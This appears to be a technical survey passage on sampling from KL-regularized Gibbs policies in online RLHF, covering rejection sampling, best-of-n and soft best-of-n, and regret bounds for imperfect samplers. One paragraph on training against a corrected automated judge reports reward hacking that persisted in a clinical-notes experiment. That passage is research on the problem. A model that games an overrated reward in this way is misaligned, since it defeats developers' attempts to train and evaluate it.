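A small δ also requires relatively little extra sampling. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a sampler like Foster and colleagues' needs at most 8M·log(4/δ) + 1 draws, where M is its limit on the ratio between the target and the reference distribution. Reducing δ from 0.1 to one in a million multiplies this bound by only about four, so the bound depends mostly on M.

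### The labels the sampler collects

The calculation so far assumes that r̂ is accurate. But r̂ is estimated from labels on responses that the imperfect sampler drew, so a proof must show that r̂ is still accurate wherever the regret depends on it.

The regret proof by Hong and colleagues is useful here because it keeps the relevant steps separate. One lemma shows that the fitted reward is close to the best candidate reward on the labeled responses, however the learner chose them, because the noise in a label doesn't depend on that choice. Another lemma bounds the sum of squared bonuses over any sequence of responses. The proof uses the sampler's distribution only when it replaces the bonuses of the sampled responses with their average under the policy.

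With an imperfect sampler this last step gives an average under π̃, while the exact-oracle gap and V_t involve averages under π̂. One can pass from one to the other at a price:

E_π̂[b²] ≤ ρ·E_π̃[b²], where ρ is the largest value of π̂(y|x)/π̃(y|x).

The bounds on the exact-oracle gap and on Σ V_t both grow by a factor of at most ρ.

This factor is harmless for a sampler that falls back on π_ref. The mixture gives every response at least 1−δ times its correct probability, so ρ ≤ 1/(1−δ), which is 1.11 at δ = 0.1. The factor is also harmless for the two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, where it raises the ratio that links the intermediate policy to the final one from e⁴ ≈ 55 to about 61.

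The regret bound can avoid ρ if the sampler is accurate enough. Bonuses are at most 1, so E_π̂[b²] exceeds E_π̃[b²] by no more than the total variation distance between the two policies. If these distances sum to order log T, the regret stays logarithmic even if the sampler never returns certain responses.

A sampler that neglects the same responses in every round can keep the learner from correcting its estimates of their rewards. Suppose the learner in the example has the correct rewards for A and B but estimates the reward of C as 0, and its sampler never returns C. An exact sampler would return C about once in 157 rounds, and the labels would soon correct the estimate. With the faulty sampler, the learner never receives a label for C. If someone repairs the sampler after a million rounds, the estimate is still 0, and the learner loses 0.067 in the next round. An exploration bonus doesn't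 help, because the sampler never returns C even though the bonus for C stays high and π̂ gives C a high probability.

Some comparison protocols partly protect against this. In the algorithms of Xie et al. and Wu et al., the second response comes from π_ref, so annotators still see everything π_ref can produce. The variance of Δ under π̂ is at most e^(R_max/β) times its variance under π_ref, so the data remain usable up to this exponential factor. This protection does not reduce the lost value, because the learner's own answers still come from the faulty sampler.

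Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a general version of the ratio condition. They study a developer who has a cheap automated judge, buys a limited number of expert labels to correct it, and then trains against the corrected judge. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution μ, their first theorem, converted to the present notation, states that

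J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β))·C_μ·Var_μ(Δ),

where C_μ is the largest ratio between μ and any Gibbs policy on the straight path from r̂ to r (the policy's probability divided by μ's). Low error on the labelled outputs therefore guarantees little if μ hardly ever produces the outputs that training will favour.

Their worked case has one good output and K bad ones. The base model gives a bad output with total probability ε, the judge overrates all the bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled. Suppose K = 100, ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, and the judge scores bad outputs +1 when their true score is −1. Their formulas then imply that after 71,000 labels on samples from the base model, there is a 95% probability that the trained model still gives bad outputs at least 73% of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if outputs are instead sampled from a μ proportional to the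 highest probability each output gets under the Gibbs policy of any plausible reward. A reward model that generalizes between similar outputs would need fewer labels than this deliberately crude correction rule. But the authors saw the same pattern in an experiment on clinical notes, where recalibrating on base-model samples did not remove the reward hacking.

### Thompson sampling with approximate posteriors

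Bandit theorists have studied a similar problem for longer, because in complex models a learner that uses Thompson sampling can only draw from its posterior approximately. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small constant error is not tolerable in general. They measure the error by the α-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL. For α above 0, an approximation can stay within any fixed error of the posterior and still lose value by choosing the worse of two options with constant probability in every round. For α below 1, it can avoid the better option altogether, if the prior favours the worse one strongly enough and outcomes of the worse one carry no information about which is better. The learner then never collects the data it needs for the posterior to concentrate.

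Phan and colleagues also give a fix for α ≤ 0, which includes the direction KL(π̃‖π̂) used here. In round t, the learner picks an option uniformly at random with probability p_t, where p_t tends to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite. Regret then grows more slowly than T, even if the allowed error is a large constant.

The repair doesn't fully carry over to a KL-regularized learner. In Phan and colleagues' setting, the posterior over which option is best ends up concentrated on a single one, and a distribution within constant KL of it has to concentrate too. The Gibbs policy stays spread out however much the learner knows, so a constant error in sampling from it keeps causing a constant loss. Occasional reference draws would fix the data, but they add regret. Making them with probability p keeps ρ at or below e^(R_max/β)/p and adds at most p·R_max regret per round. The best constant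 p is of order 1/√T, which leaves regret of order √T even if nothing else is wrong.

*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) reports that Bayesian bandit algorithms can still have linear regret when the KL divergence is kept small in only one direction, while controlling it in both directions allows sublinear regret. That fits the three-response example, where only the reversed divergence heavily penalizes leaving out C. For a KL-regularized learner, though, the errors must also shrink over time.

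### Sampling error as reward error

As noted earlier, an imperfect sampler that leaves no response out is an exact sampler for a slightly wrong reward. In terms of the learner's r̂, that reward is

r̃ = r̂ + e, where e(y) = β·log( π̃(y)/π̂(y) ),

since multiplying π_ref·exp(r̂/β) by π̃/π̂ gives a multiple of π̃. For the sampler that fails one time in ten, e is 0.019 for A, −0.020 for B and −0.024 for C.

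This suggests borrowing from the theory of misspecified rewards. The closest theorem is Hong and colleagues' guarantee for their variant of KL-UCB, which they call MR-KL-UCB (MR for "misspecification-robust"). If some candidate reward is within ζ of the true one on every response, then with high probability the regret is of order

(1/β)·[ d_E·log(NT) + T·ζ² ].

When ζ = 0, this reduces to the KL-UCB bound. For a fixed ζ > 0, the regret bound grows linearly in T with a slope proportional to ζ², so halving the misspecification divides the slope by four. For problems with H successive decisions, the extra term becomes H³·T·ζ²/β, up to logarithmic factors.

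One can't simply substitute a sampling error for ζ in this theorem:

- The misspecification enters before the sampling step, which is still exact, and a sampling error enters after it.
- The learner must know ζ. (Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses if it doesn't.)
- Feedback is in the form of scores, and an extension to comparisons is future work.
- The two terms are less separate than they look. The bonus depends on a parameter λ that must be at least of order T·ζ², and the proof seems to lose a factor of λ when it adds up the squared bonuses. With a single unknown number as the reward, they add up to about λ·log(T/λ), while the lemma gives log(T/λ). Restoring the factor would probably multiply the T·ζ² term by d_E.

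The proof method does carry over, however, and for a sampling error it becomes simpler. Suppose that the reward class contains the truth, that the learner runs the KL-UCB algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, and that |e| ≤ ζ for every response. With high probability r̂ is at least the true reward everywhere. The sampler's effective reward r̂ + e may not be, but adding the constant ζ to it leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged and makes it optimistic again. The learner therefore doesn't need to know ζ. The shifted reward exceeds the truth by at most 2b + 2ζ, and Hong and colleagues' quadratic lemma then gives

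J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ (4/β)·( E_π̃[b²] + ζ² ).

The average is now under π̃, the distribution that produced the data, so the proof needs no separate ratio condition. (The limit on e already implies ρ ≤ e^(ζ/β).) Summing over rounds gives a regret of order (1/β)·[d_E·log(NT) + T·ζ²], without the factor of e^(R_max/β) that Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's bound for non-optimistic learners would introduce.

For T·ζ² to be at most log T after a million rounds, ζ must be below 0.004. At β = 0.1, this means the sampler must get the probability of every response right to within about 4%. A rejection sampler that falls back on π_ref can meet this requirement. With δ = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, its |e| is at most 0.0022. If a sampler leaves out even one response, e is minus infinity for that response and the requirement fails.

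The table lists how fast each kind of error must shrink, ignoring constants.

| Sampler's error in round t | Keeps √T regret | Keeps log T regret | Extra condition on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence from the Gibbs policy | 1/√t | 1/t | Bounded ratio π̂/π̃ |
| Probability of falling back on π_ref | 1/√t | 1/t | None once it is below ½ |
| The same, allowing constants up to e^(R_max/β) | 1/t^(1/4) | 1/√t | None once it is below ½ |
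| Largest equivalent reward error, ζ | 1/t^(1/4) | 1/√t | None |

### The nearest published theorem

As of December 2026, no published regret theorem for KL-regularized online RLHF seems to include an explicit term for the error of an inexact sampler. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave this gap to future work.

Foster and colleagues come closest with SpannerSampling, an algorithm for rewards that are linear in d features. The learner first looks through pairs of reference responses and requests labels for those whose reward difference is poorly known. It then plays T_exp rounds with a rejection sampler. Before each call to the sampler, it sets the estimated reward difference to zero for any response whose estimate is still too uncertain. Without this truncation, an inaccurate estimate could put so much weight on a response that π_ref rarely gives that the sampler would nearly always fail. Truncation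 keeps the target within a factor of 2e²·C_cov ≈ 15·C_cov of π_ref for most prompts, and the sampler's total variation error is at most its chosen failure probability.

They set that probability to 1/T_exp. Their bound on the average value gap over the second phase is, up to logarithmic factors,

(R_max²/β)·[ d²/T_exp + d²·R_max²/(β²·T_prompt) + C_cov/T_span ],

where T_prompt is the number of prompts in the first phase and T_span the number of pairs the learner examines for each. The sampler has no term of its own, because at a failure rate of 1/T_exp it fails about once in the whole phase. Someone whose sampler fails 1% of the time can't read the resulting loss off this theorem. The convexity bound above puts the direct cost of those failures at no more than 0.01·R_max per round.

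## Rejection sampling from the reference policy

Rejection sampling produces exact draws from one distribution by drawing from another and throwing some of the draws away. It can replace the assumed oracle because it needs only responses from π_ref and their estimated rewards. (Papers on language models often use the same name for best-of-n, which has a different output distribution.) For each prompt, the learner repeats three steps:

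1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Compute its reward r(y).
3. Return y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward of any response to this prompt. Otherwise, discard y and start again.

The chance that one pass draws y and returns it is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every response, so the returned response follows the Gibbs policy exactly. Summing over all responses gives the acceptance rate,

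Z·exp(−r_max/β) = 1/C, where C is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) for this prompt.

The learner therefore needs C draws on average per returned response. C_cov is the largest C over all prompts, so the average is at most C_cov even on the hardest prompt.

In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the sampler accepts A with probability 0.018, B with probability 0.135 and C with probability 1. Its overall acceptance rate is 0.0387, or about one in 26 draws. About 23 of every 26 draws are A, and the sampler rejects nearly all of them.

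The chance of accepting nothing in n draws is (1 − 1/C)^n, which is at most e^(−n/C), so C·log(1/δ) draws are enough for a failure probability of δ. In the example, this is 119 draws for a failure probability of 1% and 357 for one in a million. The reward model scores the draws, so discarded ones take computing time but no annotator time. An exact rejection sampler therefore does not change the number of comparisons in the regret theorems.

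During learning, the sampler uses the current estimate r̂ (plus any bonus) instead of r. The relevant C is then the largest ratio of the Gibbs policy for that estimate to π_ref, and a poor estimate can make C much larger than C_cov.

### When the learner does not know the highest reward

Step 3 uses r_max, which the learner usually doesn't know, so suppose it uses a cutoff c instead. If c is above r_max, the output is still exact, but the number of draws grows by a factor of exp((c − r_max)/β). If c is below r_max, the sampler returns draws from the Gibbs policy of the reward clipped at c, because acceptance probabilities can't exceed 1 and so every reward above c has the same effect as a reward of c.

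Clipping can be a reasonable way to trade accuracy for fewer draws. With c = 0.5 in the example, the sampler needs 4.5 draws per response instead of 26. It returns C with probability 0.045 instead of 0.26, and the learner loses 0.041 in value per round, compared with 0.132 for staying with π_ref.

The SoftmaxSampler algorithm of Foster and colleagues doesn't need r_max. It takes a function f (here the estimated reward), a number M and a failure probability δ, and it sets N = 4M·log(4/δ). Then it proceeds as follows:

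1. Draw N responses from π_ref and average exp(f/β) over them. Call this average Ẑ.
2. Draw up to N more responses, and return the first one to pass a random test with acceptance probability exp(f(y)/β)/(Ẑ·M).
3. If none passes, return a fresh draw from π_ref.

The estimate Ẑ can be quite inaccurate without harming the output, because an error in Ẑ scales every acceptance probability by the same factor. This changes how often the sampler accepts but not the distribution of accepted responses. The exception is when Ẑ is so small that some acceptance probabilities would exceed 1, which causes the same clipping as a low cutoff.

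Foster and colleagues prove that if M is at least 4C, then Ẑ lies between Z/4 and 2Z with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The lower bound prevents clipping, and the upper bound keeps the acceptance rate at 1/(2M) or more, so N draws are very likely to include an acceptance. The returned response therefore follows the Gibbs policy exactly, except on an event of probability at most δ.

They also bound the divergence that determines the lost value:

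KL(π̃‖π̂) ≤ 4·(R_max/β + log N)·δ,

where π̃ is the sampler's output distribution and π̂ the exact Gibbs policy. The proof uses the fact that a sampler choosing among N draws can return any given response at most N times as often as π_ref does. With β = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1 and N equal to a million, the bound on the lost value is about 9.5·δ.

In the example, M = 104 and δ = 0.01 give N ≈ 2,480, and the sampler then needs roughly another 104 draws to accept one. The total is about 100 times the number needed with a known r_max, and nearly all of the draws go into estimating Z. For other prompts, SoftmaxSampler needs far fewer draws than a sampler that uses the general upper limit R_max as the cutoff. If the best response to a prompt has a reward of 0.3, R_max is 1 and β is 0.1, using R_max multiplies the number of draws by e⁷ ≈ 1,100. SoftmaxSampler avoids this because adding a constant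 to f changes exp(f/β) and Ẑ by the same factor.

The learner must still choose M. If M is too small, the sampler may clip the best responses, and the learner may not notice because the draws may never include one of them. SpannerSampling, which calls SoftmaxSampler, sets M from an assumed bound on C_cov.

### Targets with a few extreme ratios

C depends only on the response whose probability under the Gibbs policy is largest relative to its probability under π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives some response once in a trillion draws and the Gibbs policy gives it 22,000 times as often. C is then at least 22,000, even though the Gibbs policy almost never gives this response. A sampler that ignored it would need many fewer draws and make almost no error.

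Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws from one distribution a learner needs to select one whose distribution is within total variation ε of a target. Their method picks a cutoff M, ignores responses whose ratio π*/π_ref exceeds M, and uses rejection sampling for the rest. This takes about M·log(1/ε) draws, and the ignored responses add an error equal to their total probability under π*.

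The required M depends on what one knows about the ratio. The ratio's average under π* is 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref), so by Markov's inequality the responses with ratios above M have total probability at most (1 + χ²)/M under π*. An M of about χ²/ε is therefore enough to keep this probability to about ε. If one knows only the KL divergence, the same argument applies to the logarithm of the ratio, whose average under π* is KL(π*‖π_ref). The bound is then about KL/log M, and bringing it down to ε requires an M of about exp(KL/ε).

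These are Block and Polyanskiy's bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error doubles the number of draws under a chi-squared bound and squares the main factor in that number under a KL bound.

These bounds don't help in the three-response example, where χ² is 7.0 and KL is 0.92. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 940 draws using χ² and more than 10^16 using KL, but ordinary rejection sampling needs 60. The approximate method helps when C is much larger than χ²/ε.

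No other way of choosing among the draws can do much better than rejection sampling in the worst case. Suppose a group of responses has total probability ε/n under π_ref and 2ε under the target. The chance that n draws include any of them is at most ε, so any selection rule returns one at most half as often as it should, and the total variation error is at least ε. Here χ² is about 4εn and KL is about 2ε·log n, so n is about χ²/(4ε), or exp(KL/(2ε)). Block and Polyanskiy prove matching lower bounds for a wide family of divergences, and for most of them find a single pair of distributions that is hard for every large n. A bound on the total variation between the target and π_ref doesn't guarantee accurate sampling with any number of draws, because the target may include responses that π_ref never gives.

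The limit on selection also restricts how far rejection sampling can move a policy. Choosing among n reference draws makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under π_ref, so the resulting policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most log n. Xiong and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning against a reward model can move a language model more than 25 units of KL from its starting point. Moving it that far by selecting among reference draws would require at least e^25, or about 72 billion, draws per response.

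Ignoring responses reduces value only slightly. If the ignored responses have probability ε under π*, then π* renormalized over the remaining responses has KL divergence log(1/(1−ε)) from π*, and the learner loses about β·ε per round. For logarithmic regret, ε has to fall about as fast as 1/t, as for other sampling errors. Under the chi-squared bound, this requires about t·χ² draws in round t. Once this exceeds C·log t, exact rejection sampling needs fewer draws.

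Clipping the ratio is often better than ignoring the response. In the example, a sampler that never returns C loses 0.075 per round, nearly twice as much as the clipped sampler above, and needs slightly more draws (4.7 instead of 4.5). The clipped sampler also returns C occasionally, so annotators continue to label it.

### Sampling takes fewer draws than estimating Z

A learner must know Z to tell which ratios exceed M, and Block and Polyanskiy assume that it does. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) removes this assumption and obtains essentially the same number of draws. Its sampler assigns successive random arrival times to the draws and returns the one whose arrival time divided by its weight, exp(r/β), is smallest. Dividing every weight by Z would not change which draw is returned, so the sampler does not need Z.

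They also compare how hard it is to draw a sample with how hard it is to estimate Z. Their main tool is the coverage profile, which gives, for each M, the probability under π* that a response's ratio is at least M. In the example, the profile starts at 1, drops to 0.57 just above M = 0.47, to 0.26 just above 3.5, and to 0 just above 25.9.

Sampling depends on the profile only at a single point M, and about M·log(1/ε) draws are enough if the profile there is at most about ε. To estimate Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε, the learner needs an M at which the average height of the profile between 0 and M is below about ε/4, and then about M/ε draws. The area under the whole profile is 1 + χ², which is at least 1, so for small ε this M is at least of order 1/ε and the number of draws is at least of order 1/ε².

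The table lists the resulting numbers of draws, leaving out constants (including those inside exponents) and the required confidence level.

| What the learner knows about the target | Draws to sample within total variation ε | Draws to estimate Z within a factor 1 ± ε |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio C | C·log(1/ε) | C/ε² |
| Chi-squared divergence from π_ref | (χ²/ε)·log(1/ε) | χ²/ε² |
| KL divergence from π_ref | exp(KL/ε)·log(1/ε) | exp(KL/ε)/ε |
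| Total variation distance only | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Block and Shetty prove that estimating Z can take order 1/ε² draws even if no ratio exceeds 4. Sampling takes only order log(1/ε) draws in this case. In the three-response example, the learner needs about 70,000 draws to estimate Z with a standard error of 1%, but only 119 to produce a sample within 1% in total variation. Sampling and counting are about equally hard for many classical combinatorial problems, but those problems have structure that a general policy and reward lack.

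SoftmaxSampler estimates Z only to within a constant factor, which is much easier than estimating it precisely. Foster and colleagues also describe a version that reports the ratio π̂/π_ref for the response it returns. This version requires M ≥ 4C² instead of 4C, and the error in the logarithm of the ratio is at most C·√(2/M). In the example, keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires M ≈ 134,000, compared with 104 for sampling alone. A learner that only answers prompts can avoid this larger M, which is needed only when an algorithm uses the policy's probabilities.

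### Intermediate temperatures

For small β, even C draws per response can be far too many. Xiong and colleagues give an example in terms of a reward gap. Written with r_max and Z, the acceptance rate is

exp(−gap/β), where gap = r_max − β·log Z.

They describe the gap as the difference in reward between the best response and an average one, although β·log Z is somewhat higher than the average reward. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045, or one draw in about 22,000. In the three-response example, the gap is 0.81 and β is larger, so the acceptance rate is much higher.

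Their example explains a weakness of Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), an earlier training method. RSO fits a reward model to the preference data and uses rejection sampling to select responses that approximately follow the Gibbs policy. It then labels pairs of these responses with the reward model and trains on the pairs using Rafailov and colleagues' DPO. In practice, RSO accepts a fixed number of responses from a fixed number of candidates. With an acceptance rate of 0.00004, a few candidates cannot represent the Gibbs policy, and Xiong and colleagues warn that training on them can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

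Their remedy is to lower the temperature in stages. They choose a decreasing sequence β₁ > β₂ > … > β_N = β and treat π_ref as the policy for an infinite β₀. Stage i draws from the Gibbs policy for β_(i−1) and accepts a response with probability

exp( (1/β_i − 1/β_(i−1))·(r(y) − r_max) ).

Responses accepted at stage i follow the Gibbs policy for β_i. For a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the proposed schedule has 11 stages. If 1/β increases by the same amount at each stage, each stage accepts with probability exp(−10/11) ≈ 0.40.

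These rates are correct for each stage alone, but they multiply across stages. Let Z_i be the partition function for β_i. The acceptance rate of stage i is Z_i/Z_(i−1) times exp(−(1/β_i − 1/β_(i−1))·r_max). When the rates are multiplied, every intermediate Z_i cancels, which leaves Z·exp(−r_max/β), the acceptance rate of one-step rejection sampling. In the three-response example, four equal stages have acceptance rates of 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.52, whose product is 0.0387. A learner that sends reference draws through all four filters still needs 26 draws per returned response, and with the 11 stages it needs 22,000.

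The stages reduce the number of draws only if the learner can sample afresh from each intermediate policy, for instance by training a model on the responses accepted so far. The draws needed at each stage then add up instead of multiplying. Each of the 11 stages needs about 2.5 draws per accepted response, for a total of 27. In the smaller example, the total falls from 26 to 9.

This replaces the sampling assumption with an assumption about training, since each trained model has to match its intermediate Gibbs policy. If a model gives some response half as often as it should, the next stage inherits this error. The acceptance rule can correct part of the error, because a language model can compute the probability it gives to any particular response. But if the model never gives a response, no later stage can restore it, even with this correction.

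The first stage may also fail to find the best responses. If π_ref gives a good answer to a prompt once in 22,000 draws, a training set with a few accepted responses per prompt will almost never contain one. Training can then raise the probability of good answers only by generalizing from other responses or other prompts. Language models often generalize in this way, but the calculation of acceptance rates doesn't measure how well they do so.

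### What the experiments tested

Xiong and colleagues tested a multi-step version of RSO on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using prompts from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. In place of human annotators, a larger reward model labelled the original preference data and scored the final models.

The experiment had three stages instead of the calculation's 11, with KL weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 25,000 prompts per stage. The description implies but does not state that each later stage drew its candidates from the model trained in the previous stage. If the gap were 1, exact rejection sampling would accept about 14% of candidates in the first stage, 26% in the second and 0.13% in the third, so the third stage would need nearly 800 draws per accepted response. The experiment instead accepted two out of every eight candidates.

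It also used a much weaker tilt for selecting responses than for training. The rejection sampler's β was 3 in every stage, so it kept a response whose reward was one unit below the best with probability exp(−1/3) ≈ 0.72. Ordinary RSO used a rejection β of 0.5 and a training β of 0.1. Xiong and colleagues chose these values for performance, and they report that RSO's developers had seen a similar pattern. In practice, both methods worked better when the samples did not follow the Gibbs policy that the theory prescribes. Most of the change in the model presumably came from training on pairs labelled by the reward model.

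The table gives average scores from the larger reward model and win rates against DPO according to the same model. The "new prompts" come from a different dataset.

| Method | Score, original prompts | Score, new prompts | Wins against DPO, original prompts | Wins against DPO, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 50% |
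| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% | 55% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% | 64% |

GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to 100 prompts from each dataset. Against DPO, multi-step RSO won 37 times and lost 24 on the original prompts, and won 35 and lost 14 on the new ones. RSO won 36 and lost 30 on the original prompts, and won 25 and lost 21 on the new ones. Only the 35 to 14 result is clearly beyond what chance would explain. Longer answers don't account for the improvement, since the average length was 240 for multi-step RSO, 241 for DPO and 275 for RSO.

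Multi-step RSO was therefore a better training method in this setting, even though the researchers used the scoring model to pick the best version of DPO. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better sampling, because multi-step RSO also had three rounds of training on responses from increasingly good models, which might have helped with any reasonable selection rule. The experiment didn't measure how far the accepted responses were from the Gibbs policy, so it gives no error to put into a regret bound. A separate method that requested new labels during training scored slightly higher than multi-step RSO, at 2.67 and 2.46.

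### Markov chains and sequential Monte Carlo

Two other families of samplers avoid computing Z, but neither removes the dependence on coverage in general. The simplest Markov chain keeps a current response, draws a new one from π_ref, and moves to it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_current)/β)). It doesn't need r_max, but the standard bound on its total variation error after n steps is (1 − 1/C)^n, which is also the chance that rejection sampling accepts nothing in n draws. Chains that change a few tokens at a time can be faster, but no theorem guarantees this for language models in general. Such a chain can take exponentially long to move between groups of good responses if all the text in between has a low reward. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many partial responses in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Its output approaches the Gibbs policy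 as the number of partial responses grows, but the number needed can be exponential in the length of the text if there is no way to predict which beginnings will lead to high rewards. With no information about the reward until the end, the method amounts to choosing among complete draws from π_ref, and the lower bounds of Block and Polyanskiy apply. By contrast, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* analyses a random walk that can delete tokens as well as add them, and proves that its running time is polynomial in the response length if its predictions of the average of exp(r/β) over possible continuations are always within a constant factor of the true values.

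## Best-of-n and its softened versions

Best-of-n is a popular way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The learner draws n responses from π_ref, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Unlike a rejection sampler, it always returns a response after n draws and needs no cutoff or estimate of Z. It also doesn't use β, although the Gibbs policy depends heavily on β.

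### What best-of-n samples from

Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, so that F(y) = 0.9 means y is at the 90th percentile. Suppose that rewards are continuous, so ties never happen. Best-of-n returns y if y is one of the n draws and the other n−1 all score lower. Since y can be in any of n positions, the output distribution is

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y)·n·F(y)^(n−1).

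Writing F^(n−1) as exp((n−1)·log F) shows that best-of-n is a Gibbs policy with reward log F and KL weight 1/(n−1). Best-of-n therefore solves a KL-regularized problem exactly, but with a reward that depends only on how responses rank. If the reward of the best response rises from 1 to 10, best-of-n doesn't change, while the Gibbs policy for r puts almost all its probability on that response.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two policies coincide. The exponents (n−1)·log F and r/β must differ only by a constant, which requires

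F = exp((r − b)/((n−1)β)) for rewards r up to a maximum b.

In other words, each reward is b minus an exponentially distributed shortfall with mean (n−1)β. With β = 0.1 and n = 8, the mean shortfall must be 0.7. For a given reward distribution and β, at most one n satisfies this, and that n would have to be the same for every prompt. An exponential shortfall also has no upper limit, so under the regret proofs' assumption that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, best-of-n with continuous rewards never exactly matches the Gibbs policy for r.

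How closely best-of-n matches the Gibbs policy depends on the shape of the reward distribution, and little on whether rewards are continuous. Balasundaram and Rameshwar take d equally likely responses with rewards spaced to fit the formula above, and find that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the Gibbs policy is about n/(8(n−2)d²). For n = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.000016.

They also extend an earlier result about long texts, which assumes that rewards add up over tokens, that each token depends on a limited context, and that n grows like exp(δm) with the text length m. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between best-of-n and a Gibbs policy, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. Even a δ of 0.1 requires about 22,000 draws for a text of 100 tokens. However, regret depends on the total divergence, which can keep growing. For independent tokens, a rough calculation puts the total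 at about ½·log m, because the reward of the best draw varies by about β while the Gibbs policy's reward varies by an amount of order √m.

### Distance from the reference policy

For continuous rewards, the divergence of best-of-n from π_ref has a simple formula. The percentile of the returned response has density n·u^(n−1) between 0 and 1, and the average of log u under this density is −1/n. Averaging log(n·F^(n−1)) then gives

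KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = log n − (n−1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which papers on RLHF had for years treated as always exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. Best-of-n then returns a response y with probability F(y)^n minus the nth power of the probability that a draw scores strictly lower than y. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

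The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. This is negligible for long answers and moderate n. The error can be large for short answers, such as multiple-choice letters, because it grows like log n once n is well above 1/p, where p is the best answer's probability.

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate of the KL divergence that uses only the reference probability of the returned response. For best-of-8 in the three-response example, the estimate averages 0.73, while the true divergence is 0.68 and the bound is 1.20. Researchers who plot reward against KL using the bound can therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is.

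### The loss in every round

In the three-response example with β = 0.25, best-of-8 returns A only if all eight draws are A, which has probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Its distribution over (A, B, C) is (0.43, 0.49, 0.08), while the target Gibbs policy is (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). Best-of-8 therefore gives A nearly the right probability but returns B too often and C too rarely. Its divergence from the Gibbs policy is 0.131, so the learner loses β × 0.131 ≈ 0.033 per round.

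The loss is smallest at n = 7, where it is still 0.032. As n grows further, the policy moves past the Gibbs policy toward always answering C. Best-of-26, which uses as many draws as rejection sampling needs on average, loses 0.105. Best-of-100 loses 0.156, more than the 0.132 lost by staying with π_ref.

This bias recurs in every round, even if the learner knows the reward perfectly. Regret against the Gibbs policy therefore grows linearly, to about 33,000 over a million rounds of best-of-8. No schedule for n prevents linear growth, because the regret is at least 0.032 per round for every n.

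The many papers that report near-optimal results for best-of-n usually compare its reward instead with the highest reward possible at the same KL divergence from π_ref, which amounts to choosing β after the fact. In the example, best-of-8 does quite well by that standard, with an average reward of 0.323 against 0.353 for the best policy at the same divergence. Papers also often measure win rate, which depends only on ranks. For continuous rewards, best-of-n beats a reference draw with probability n/(n+1), or 89% for n = 8, and Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general. A developer who cares about win rates has less reason to imitate the Gibbs policy for r.

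Best-of-n can also give the learner poor data. With continuous rewards, best-of-8 returns a response at the 10th percentile 8·0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0000008 times as often as π_ref does. The Gibbs policy for rewards between 0 and 1 returns any response at least e^(−4) ≈ 0.018 times as often when β = 0.25. If the reward model has mistakenly ranked a good response that low, annotators will almost never see it in best-of-8 output. (The loss matters less if the learner uses best-of-n only for the second, exploring response, which the usual regret doesn't count.)

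### Soft best-of-n

A small change to the last step makes the method converge to the right policy. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring draw, soft best-of-n keeps draw i with probability

exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced this method with an adjustable selection temperature. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high temperature gives π_ref. When the temperature is β, the output distribution converges to the Gibbs policy as n grows.

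To see why, work out the probability of returning y. By symmetry, it is n times the probability that y is the first draw and the method selects it:

π_soft(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·E[1/Ẑ_y],

where Ẑ_y is the average of exp(r/β) over y and n−1 fresh reference draws. As n grows, Ẑ_y approaches Z by the law of large numbers, and the formula becomes that of the Gibbs policy. When rewards are bounded, 1/Ẑ_y is bounded too, so its average also converges.

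The same formula gives an error bound for finite n. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/Ẑ_y is at least one over the average of Ẑ_y, and therefore

π*(y)/π_soft(y) ≤ 1 + (π*(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)/n.

Taking logarithms and averaging under π* gives the paper's main theorem, which in the present notation is

KL(π*‖π_soft) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)/n).

For rewards between 0 and 1, χ² is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), or about 5,500 at β = 0.1. In the worst case, the theorem then guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only with about 550,000 draws.

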